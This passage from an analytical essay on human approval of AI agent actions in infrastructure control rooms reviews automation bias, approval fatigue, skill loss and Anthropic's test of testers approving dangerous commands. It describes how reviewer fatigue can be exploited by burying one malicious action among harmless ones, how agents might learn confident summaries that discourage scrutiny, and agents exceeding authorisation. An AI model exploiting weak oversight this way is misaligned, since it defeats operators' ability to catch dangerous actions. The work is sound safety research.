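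Even that gain is useful, and the general argument has merit. But it assumes that the person keeps looking as carefully as before while the AI audits the work. According to the paper, the benefit also depends on whether people cross-reference and act on the AI's prompts. An approver instead starts from the agent's answer and looks for a reason to refuse it, so the 80% that the person achieves alone may no longer apply.

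### How well the methods predict errors

In the 1990s the British researcher Barry Kirwan asked 30 assessors to estimate the error rates for 30 tasks whose true rates he knew but they did not. Some used THERP, some HEART and the rest a third method. About 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true value. That is respectable for such a difficult subject, and often accurate enough to tell a risky task from a safe one, but it is much less helpful for assessing a human approver. If an estimated error rate of 0.1 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the operator might miss anywhere from one dangerous recommendation in 100 to all of them.

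Later researchers compared predictions with how real nuclear crews performed in simulators, first at Halden in Norway and then in the United States. Different methods often gave different predictions for the same action, and so did different teams using the same method, largely because the teams disagreed about what the crew would find difficult. This is consistent with the SPAR-H example, where the answer depended on why time was short.

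Other reviews were less demanding. NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* compares each method with a list of recommended practices and describes its strengths, limits and data sources. This helps an analyst choose a method, but a method can follow good practice and still predict badly.

A more basic objection is that these methods describe the wrong job. Swain and Guttmann's chapters deal with displays, switches, valves, written procedures and checks of other people's work. A procedure usually makes it clear afterwards whether the operator did the right thing, but an approver may have no procedure, and faces an articulate recommendation that is nearly always correct. None of the standard tables has an entry for how persuasive a wrong explanation is. Ekanem (2013), in *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)*, makes a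 related criticism of the whole field, arguing that its methods lack an explicit causal model of how people think and that analysts struggle to reproduce one another's results.

Defenders can answer that newer methods start from cognition. In 2021, NRC published a dependence model that traces how one failure changes the context for the next action and which kinds of mental error then become more likely. The model suits an approver quite well, because a wrong forecast from the agent changes what the operator expects to see, and the analyst can ask how this affects the operator's reading of the pressure display. But the model was built around successive human actions, and someone would have to show that it also works when the earlier failure is a machine's. NRC has also paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for the way a related method adjusts error probabilities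 for working conditions, so the numbers remain under review even for nuclear operators.

Another answer is that critics expect too much of the figures. Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their figures should be adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and working practices within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. An owner can then use THERP to argue that a separate pressure reading is worth more than a second signature, without believing that the approver's true error probability is 0.01. This seems the soundest use of the methods for now, but it does not give the owner a number to enter in the calculation for the trip.

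To find out how reliable approval is in practice, the owner has to observe the approvers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) covers an industry with different hazards but the same problem, since an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy in practice than its configuration specifies. It calls for records of how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of reviews. It also calls for tests in which reviewers receive harmless but materially wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. If a control room's records show operators accepting setpoints in less time than it takes to open the second screen, the owner should remove the approval credit, whatever error probability SPAR-H gives.

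## Automation bias: accepting wrong recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the automation missed it. Airline pilots and radiologists show this bias even with software they know can be wrong, so operators who accept setpoints without opening the second screen are not necessarily lazy or badly trained.

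### Wrong advice and missing advice

A person who follows wrong advice makes a commission error. For example, the pressure station's agent recommends 1.75 bar because its flow meter is faulty, and the operator approves it even though a separate logger shows ample pressure across the town. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the software did not report it. Suppose the agent's weather feed stops updating on a mild afternoon before a cold night. The agent doesn't recommend raising the setpoint, and the operator, who has stopped reading the forecast at the start of each shift, doesn't notice that it needs to be raised.

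Mandatory approval can catch only commission errors. When the agent fails to recommend a needed action, the operator has no request to reject, and the approval log shows no error. To catch omissions, the owner has to give operators monitoring that runs whether or not the agent makes a recommendation, such as a fixed check of the forecast and the network pressures.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The students had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong directives on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could err and that the gauges were always right.

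Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students using an automated aid overlooked 41% of the events the aid missed, while students without one overlooked 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong directives, even though the correct readings were on the same screen.

The aid did improve overall performance. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives an average of 88.7 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.7 without it. But the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so the students who used it averaged only 0.7 more correct responses than they would have by always following it.

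The students had to divide their attention, as control room operators do, but the experiment otherwise had little in common with a control room. The students had seconds to respond and nothing at stake. The aid also failed on 12% of events, whereas only one in 10,000 recommendations reaching the station's approver would be dangerous. That rarity probably makes the approver's task harder.

### Why people follow it

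The most obvious explanation for automation bias is that people accept recommendations to avoid the work of checking them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. If so, an approver who must log in to another system for an independent reading will probably defer more than one who sees the reading alongside the request.

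Learned trust must play some part, since people have little reason to keep checking an aid that is usually right, but it can't explain everything. Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong directives even though they underestimated its accuracy, believing that about 82% of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94%. Students who thought it gave more wrong directives did make fewer errors. Errors of both kinds were also more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66.

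Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, focuses on attention. They argue that automation bias overlaps with complacency, which means checking automation too little, and that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Experts and novices are both susceptible to complacency, and simple practice does not cure it. Some people look at an instrument that contradicts the automation's advice and follow the advice anyway, apparently without taking in the reading. An owner therefore can't assume that an operator who opened a second screen compared its reading with the recommendation.

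Anchoring may help explain this. Once people have seen an answer, they tend to judge later evidence from that starting point. In simulated flights that Aviation Today describes, airline pilots received a false engine-fire message. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. What approvers say in interviews is therefore weak evidence of what they checked.

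### Professionals who received wrong advice

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights around bad weather. Ten sketched their own routes, and the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also have the computer find the shortest route within limits they set. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem, and they could still use the other tools.

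In one case the suggested route was poor because the software treated the weather forecast as certain. Parasuraman and Manzey report that pilots who received suggestions automatically explored fewer alternatives and tended to accept the poor route. Of the older experiments, this is probably the most like the pressure station, because the pilots were professionals with time to think, they could reject the advice, and the software ignored uncertainty in its data. The experiment also suggests that an owner can reduce the problem by having the software wait until the operator asks for a suggestion, without changing what the software can do.

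Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' experience and their performance. Experience did help in a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

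| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the primary evidence in front of them, which many approvers lack, and even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. But rating a mammogram involves judgement, so some of the changes may have been between neighbouring categories. An operator who accepts 2.3 bar on a system that should stay below 1.8 makes a more obvious mistake.

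Language models give fluent reasons for their advice, which might make it more persuasive. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the 44 physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, and the other half received error-free ones. The results paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports average scores of about 73% with the errors and 85% without them. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

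That average includes three cases with unaltered advice. If the errors affected only the other three, scores on those were about 28 points lower. The trial was small and used written cases, but wrong advice lowered scores even though participants had received the kind of general AI training that an owner might offer approvers.

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports the experiment closest to process control. In it, 24 participants ran a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended how to manage them. Many looked at too little information to verify the diagnosis, and those who followed a wrong one tended to have checked least. The task resembles control-room work, but the aid was not a language model and the participants were not licensed operators. Skitka also studied decisions about a nuclear plant, but only with written scenarios.

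There appears to be no published trial in which working grid, gas or nuclear operators received deliberately wrong advice from a language model. Borrowing a rate from another field is risky, but it can show how much is at stake. If the station's approver accepted 65% of dangerous recommendations, as the students did, 0.13 agent errors a year would reach the trip. Adding the 0.1 controller failures a year, the trip would need a PFD of about 4.3×10⁻⁴. Most of the benefit of approval would be lost, since the earlier figures were 8.3×10⁻⁴ for an approver who misses one in ten and 3.3×10⁻⁴ with no approver.

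### When people and machines do better together

Automation bias does not mean that people are better off without the software. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 physicians in which access to a language model produced no significant improvement, although the model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. The physicians with access to the model must often have failed to use good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

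Later results are somewhat more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care. It also suggests that training in AI or a workflow designed for collaboration may increase the benefit, although its own experiment showed signs of overreliance.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But when people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. In one experiment on identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the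 AI 73% and the two together 69%. A plausible reason is that people who know a subject well are better at telling when the AI is wrong.

The pattern is a problem for mandatory approval, because an owner would normally install an agent that is better than operators at routine forecasts. But most of these experiments measured average accuracy, and an approver is there to stop the rare dangerous recommendation. An approver who made the average setpoint slightly worse could still be worth having if they reliably rejected dangerous recommendations such as 2.3 bar, but an overall accuracy figure would not show this benefit.

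### Losing the skill to disagree

Operators need to know the work to tell when an agent is wrong, and using the agent may erode that knowledge. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem for industrial process operators. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, then expect the same people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill and an up-to-date understanding of the plant, which operators get from doing the work. Automation removes that practice and leaves operators with the abnormal situations, which require more skill than the ordinary ones.

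Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they learned to run it by hand, which their successors never did. A pilot project staffed by experienced people could therefore overstate how well human approval works. At the pressure station, an operator hired after the agent arrived might work for five years without choosing a setpoint for a severe frost, then have to decide whether the agent's choice is sensible.

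The best-known recent measurement comes from colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths (Budzyń et al., 2025). The study covered only procedures that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

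The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. It also covered only a few months and could not show whether the doctors had lost skill or had just become less attentive when the AI was off. Still, these doctors carried out the procedure by hand throughout and had help only with detection, whereas an operator who stops choosing setpoints gives up more of the job. Many grid and nuclear operators rehearse emergencies in simulators, which may slow the loss of skill if they sometimes practise without the agent.

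In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise agents do less of the underlying work, lose the judgement that supervision requires, and tire of requests that rarely need a refusal. They also describe a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

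The paper contains no new measurements to support this argument. It relies on older research on automation, software developers' accounts of supervising coding agents, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence shows how a control-room operator's judgement changes over years of approving setpoints.

To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to think that supervising agents is harder, but they don't show that operators who regularly practice unaided would fail to keep up. Lost practice seems a more likely cause of the damage than supervision itself. The feedback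 loop also depends on how the vendor trains the agent, so an owner could forbid the vendor from training on approvals.

### What reduces the bias

One way to counter anchoring is to have operators decide before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs with 199 people, who replaced ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an infrastructure owner who relies on operators' feedback may choose a less effective design.

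Deciding first can also lead people to reject correct recommendations. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested the method with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. At the pressure station, an operator who decides first might reject the 2.3 bar recommendation, but also a correct increase before a freezing night. The method did not lengthen the radiologists' work, but it makes most sense where wrongly approving a recommendation is much worse than wrongly refusing one.

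Explanations are the easiest remedy for vendors to supply. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that a stated rationale gives a physician something to verify. But Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that although people and AI together outperformed either alone, explanations did not add to the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly concludes that, in medicine, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation might still help if it names a reading that the operator can check on a separate instrument.

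Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing an AI's confidence helped people to trust it more when it was likely to be right and less when it was not. This alone did not improve their decisions, partly because people can correct an AI only when they know something it does not. At the station, an agent that relies on a faulty flow meter may also report high confidence in a dangerous setpoint, so the mismatch warning suggested earlier would probably be more useful than a confidence display.

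Training is among the better-supported ways to reduce acceptance of wrong recommendations. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka told one group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. That group followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong directives (43%), compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but the training had no effect on omissions. Telling students that they must verify every directive made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one or having a second crew member. The EU's AI Act also relies on awareness by expecting overseers of high-risk systems to know about automation bias.

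Letting people experience failures during training seems to help too. After Bahner and colleagues exposed participants to rare failures of a diagnostic aid, the participants checked its later recommendations more thoroughly, though still incompletely. The experiment was too small to show how many wrong approvals this would prevent. It also doesn't show how long the effect lasts once people have gone back to receiving good advice for months, which is a reason to test approvers with planted errors in normal work.

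Studies conflict on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel responsible. Control room professionals are already accountable, so adding a signature to the approval screen may change little.

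None of these measures does much to prevent omissions or loss of skill. The most promising approach to both is to have people do some of the work themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people became better at noticing automation failures after a period of doing the automated task by hand. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend regular work without AI. The station's owner could switch the agent off for one shift a week, including some in winter, and have operators choose the setpoints from the forecast and the instruments. The owner would lose some of the agent's savings on those shifts and would have to keep the fixed limits and the trip in service, because the operators would also make mistakes.

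## Approval fatigue: too many requests, too few errors

Operators who choose setpoints unaided for one shift a week would still spend their other shifts approving the agent's requests, nearly all of them harmless. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as these requests accumulate. It happens partly because attention fades during a long watch and partly because approving becomes a habit. Both problems get worse when errors are rare, because people are more likely to miss an error when they hardly ever see one.

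### Long watches and rare errors

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines late in a shift. His volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported each double step. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

Mackworth's signals vanished within a second, but an approval request stays on the screen until the operator answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for radiologists, who can look at an image for as long as they like. People still miss rare targets even without a time limit. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among overlapping, half-transparent pictures. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that misses in a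 mock baggage search of this kind rose four-fold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Experts also miss more errors when errors are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, spreading them over nine months so that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways too, but high stakes did not prevent the higher miss rate, since the radiologists believed the patients in their normal work were real.

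Dangerous recommendations at the pressure station are a hundred times rarer than the cancers in that study. If five operators share the agent's 2,000 recommendations a year, each will see a dangerous one about once in 25 years. Some evidence suggests that the miss rate keeps rising as targets get rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

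Rarity and wandering attention may be connected. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Some misses are hasty keystrokes, which people can correct if they get the chance. A control system that waited a minute before applying an approved setpoint would give operators that chance with little downside.

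Most other remedies have failed in the laboratory. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several that failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the image a person had not looked at. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards helped somewhat, but rarity had a stronger effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, worked, and they also increased false alarms.

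Becker and colleagues had more success when they scattered extra known targets through the task, apparently because people then expected targets more often. This mostly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones. If a control room planted only setpoints that were too high, its operators might get no better at noticing ones that were too low. All of these experiments had people look for an object in a picture, so they are only a rough guide to how people judge a recommended pressure.

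### Prompts that become routine

A 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought when it looks like familiar boilerplate. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners using AI agents similarly described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the burden of review contributed to 105 of 290 user reports, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Even if a control room doesn't allow agents to act without asking, operators can still approve requests unread.

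In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers' comments on individual lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

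Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But developers updated the agents during the study, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. Both explanations fit the data. The difference matters less to a safety engineer than it might seem, because an operator who checks less for a good reason is still less likely to catch the errors that remain.

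### What control rooms learned from alarms

Control rooms had a similar problem with alarms long before AI agents. In 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. No one can read, understand and act on an alarm every two or three seconds. Engineers call this an alarm flood, and the industry responded with limits on how many alarms an operator should receive.

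The usual limits on alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. Under EEMUA 191, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. It also says that an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset, and that more than 100 is excessive. ISA-18.2 gives about 150 alarms a day for each operating position as an acceptable average and about 300 as the maximum manageable. It defines a flood as ten or more alarms in ten minutes. Both documents have had several editions, so an owner should check these numbers against the current text.

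The pressure station's five or six approval requests a day are negligible by these standards, but control room operators rarely look after only one station. If the agent advised on 30 similar stations, it would generate about 164 requests a day, slightly more than the acceptable number of alarms, and operators would have to handle these on top of the alarms themselves. Approval also takes longer than many alarm responses. If a full comparison with independent readings took ten minutes per request, 164 requests would take more than 27 hours of work a day. Alarm limits are therefore too high for approvals, and an owner who used them would be relying on operators to skip most of the checking.

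Averages also understate the operators' workload in the worst hours. A cold front would change the forecast for all 30 stations at once, so the agent might recommend 30 new setpoints within a few minutes, while falling pressures set off alarms. The operators would have little time to check each request, even though a wrong setpoint could do the most damage in those hours.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

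The largest direct test of human approval comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people who approve the agent's commands one by one with a classifier, a language model that decides whether each command may run.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

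The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

That fall is consistent with approval fatigue, but the 17% may matter more. People approved about five in six dangerous commands even before fatigue had much time to build up, so keeping sessions short would leave most of the problem in place. Anthropic also does not say whether the dangerous prompt's position was random. If it came later for testers who clicked through prompts quickly, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

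Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

Anthropic found that, in real use, users approved 97% of single permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A high approval rate proves little on its own, because most commands are safe. A perfect approver at the pressure station would accept 99.99% of recommendations. The contrast with plans is more informative because it suggests that the same users push back when they can assess what they are shown. However, a developer may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or uses a method they dislike, rather than because they noticed a danger.

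Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were doing coding work and had nothing at stake. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning live computer systems, themselves. That caution should apply at least as strongly to gas and electricity. In giving this advice, Anthropic is assuming that people will review those changes much more carefully than the testers did.

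The classifier isn't an obvious replacement either. It is a learned component, and its 11% miss rate falls just short of the one-in-ten standard for crediting an alarm response. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent.

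### The pressure station with a measured miss rate

The testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. If the station's operators did the same, about 0.173 dangerous recommendations a year (0.2 × 0.864) would reach the trip. To keep dangerous overpressure below 10⁻⁴ a year, the trip would need a PFD of about 5.8×10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3, the same level it would need with no approval step. A trip bought on the one-in-ten assumption, with a PFD of 5×10⁻³, would allow dangerous overpressure at more than eight times the tolerable frequency.

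The next table puts this result beside other miss rates. The last column adds the 0.1 failures a year of the station's ordinary controller.

| Share of dangerous recommendations approved | Where the figure comes from | Required PFD, agent's errors only | Required PFD with controller failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Convention for alarm response | 5.0×10⁻³ (SIL 2) | 8.3×10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) |
| 30% | Radiologists, rare cancers | 1.7×10⁻³ (SIL 2) | 6.3×10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) |
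| 65% | Students with a flight simulator aid | 7.7×10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) | 4.3×10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) |
| 86.4% | Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 5.8×10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) | 3.7×10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) |
| 95% | Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5.3×10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) | 3.4×10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) |
| 100% | No credit for approval | 5.0×10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) | 3.3×10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) |

Applying the testers' miss rate to licensed operators is an untested assumption. Operators may miss fewer dangerous requests because they know their plant, answer for the consequences and, at a single station, see far fewer requests in a shift than the testers saw in a session. But they may miss more because dangerous requests would be much rarer and harder to recognize. The test used clearly dangerous commands, while a request for 1.75 bar with a plausible explanation is not clearly dangerous. I would not be surprised if the true miss rate were well below 86% or close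 to it, and that range is a poor basis for giving approval any credit. The table still shows an owner that the trip's requirement changes little once approvers miss more than about two-thirds of dangerous requests.

### When more review lets more through

Requests for review can also crowd each other out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a guard that scores the risk of each action and sends those above a threshold to a person. After ℓ reviews, that person catches a dangerous action with probability

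r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches everything in the first 50 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one. After 90 reviews, the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, 83 of which were labeled as needing approval or an outright block. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, but a low one tires the reviewer, so the least danger gets through at a threshold somewhere in between.

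| Reviewer capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This doesn't mean that any cut in reviews makes a system safer. If a share q of actions is dangerous and the guard picks n of them for review at random, the reviewer catches on average

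q × [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n)]

which keeps rising with n, because r never falls below 0.2. Escalating less helps only if the guard mostly leaves out harmless actions, which would otherwise use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives.

Turan says that the result follows from an assumed fatigue curve and that a study of real reviewers would have to confirm it. Unlike in a control room, the model's reviewer never rests and two-thirds of the actions are dangerous. The reviewer is also perfect when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers started at about 17% and fell to 5%. On those figures, eliminating fatigue would recover only about 12 percentage points.

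In the model, an attacker can also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. With a guard that escalates 26%, the attacker needs about 100. An attacker who could falsify readings from many gas stations might generate that many requests without tampering with the agent.

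### Fewer requests, or better ones

The easiest approval requests to remove are those for actions that cannot affect the plant. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area with restricted access, cut prompts by 84%. A utility could let its agent run simulations without asking. The Greek control-room prototype, by contrast, requires operators to approve a simulated line outage and two forecasts. That was useful for testing the approval gate, but in daily work it would use up operators' attention on requests that cannot harm anyone.

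Approving plans rather than individual setpoints would also reduce the number of requests. The station's operator could approve one schedule for the day instead of 48 half-hourly setpoints. The schedule would appear as a curve beside the forecast and the town's expected demand, so a slow fall to 1.2 bar before a freezing morning would be visible. A larger share of requests would also contain errors. If each setpoint has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous and the errors are independent, about one schedule in 209 contains a dangerous setpoint, so operators would see one about every seven months.

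But one careless approval then covers a whole day, during which the forecast may change. The gate would have to reject any setpoint that departs from the approved schedule, and the agent would have to ask for approval again when conditions move outside the range assumed in the plan. If it had to ask every hour, the operator would be back to approving single steps.

Escalating actions according to their consequences reserves human review for the decisions that matter most. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend that automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar. At the station, a change of up to 0.05 bar might pass through the gate without approval, provided the gate also tracked the total change since the last approval.

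Some dangerous recommendations will end up in the unreviewed group. If that group contains a share s of them, and the approver misses a share m of the rest, the share that gets through is

s + (1 − s)m

If 20% of errors are in requests that skip review (s) and approvers miss 10% of the rest (m), 28% get through, compared with 10% if approvers reviewed everything at the same standard. But if approvers miss 86.4% of errors when they review everything, they break even by lowering their miss rate to just 83% on the requests they still review. An owner with good approvers therefore risks much more by exempting the wrong requests than an owner whose approvers already miss most errors.

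People don't necessarily read more carefully when they get fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

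The rules participants set cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but that group blocked only about 40% of the seven unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan did not test the reason. Yan also added some participants to the rules group later, without random assignment. For infrastructure, the result is an argument for having safety engineers set the boundaries, with firm refusals where possible, instead of letting each operator choose.

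Reid and colleagues advise limiting the load directly with a request budget, which sets the maximum sustainable number of reviews for each reviewer, risk level and period. If an operator can give a quarter of a 12-hour shift to approvals and each takes ten minutes, the budget is 18 a shift. When requests exceed the budget, Reid and colleagues would slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The overflow should not be approved automatically, because that would remove the check at the busiest times. Pausing agents is also risky, because a necessary increase might be waiting in the queue on a freezing morning. Requests therefore need an order of priority that does not depend on how urgent the agent rates them.

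Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating operators between tasks, adding deliberate friction to keep them engaged, and monitoring to flag low-quality approvals. Rotation should help with tiredness and habit, but it doesn't address the rarity of dangerous recommendations, because each operator would see even fewer of them.

Making approval requests more informative may help more than reducing their number. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that explain the combined consequence of an agent's steps. In its example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

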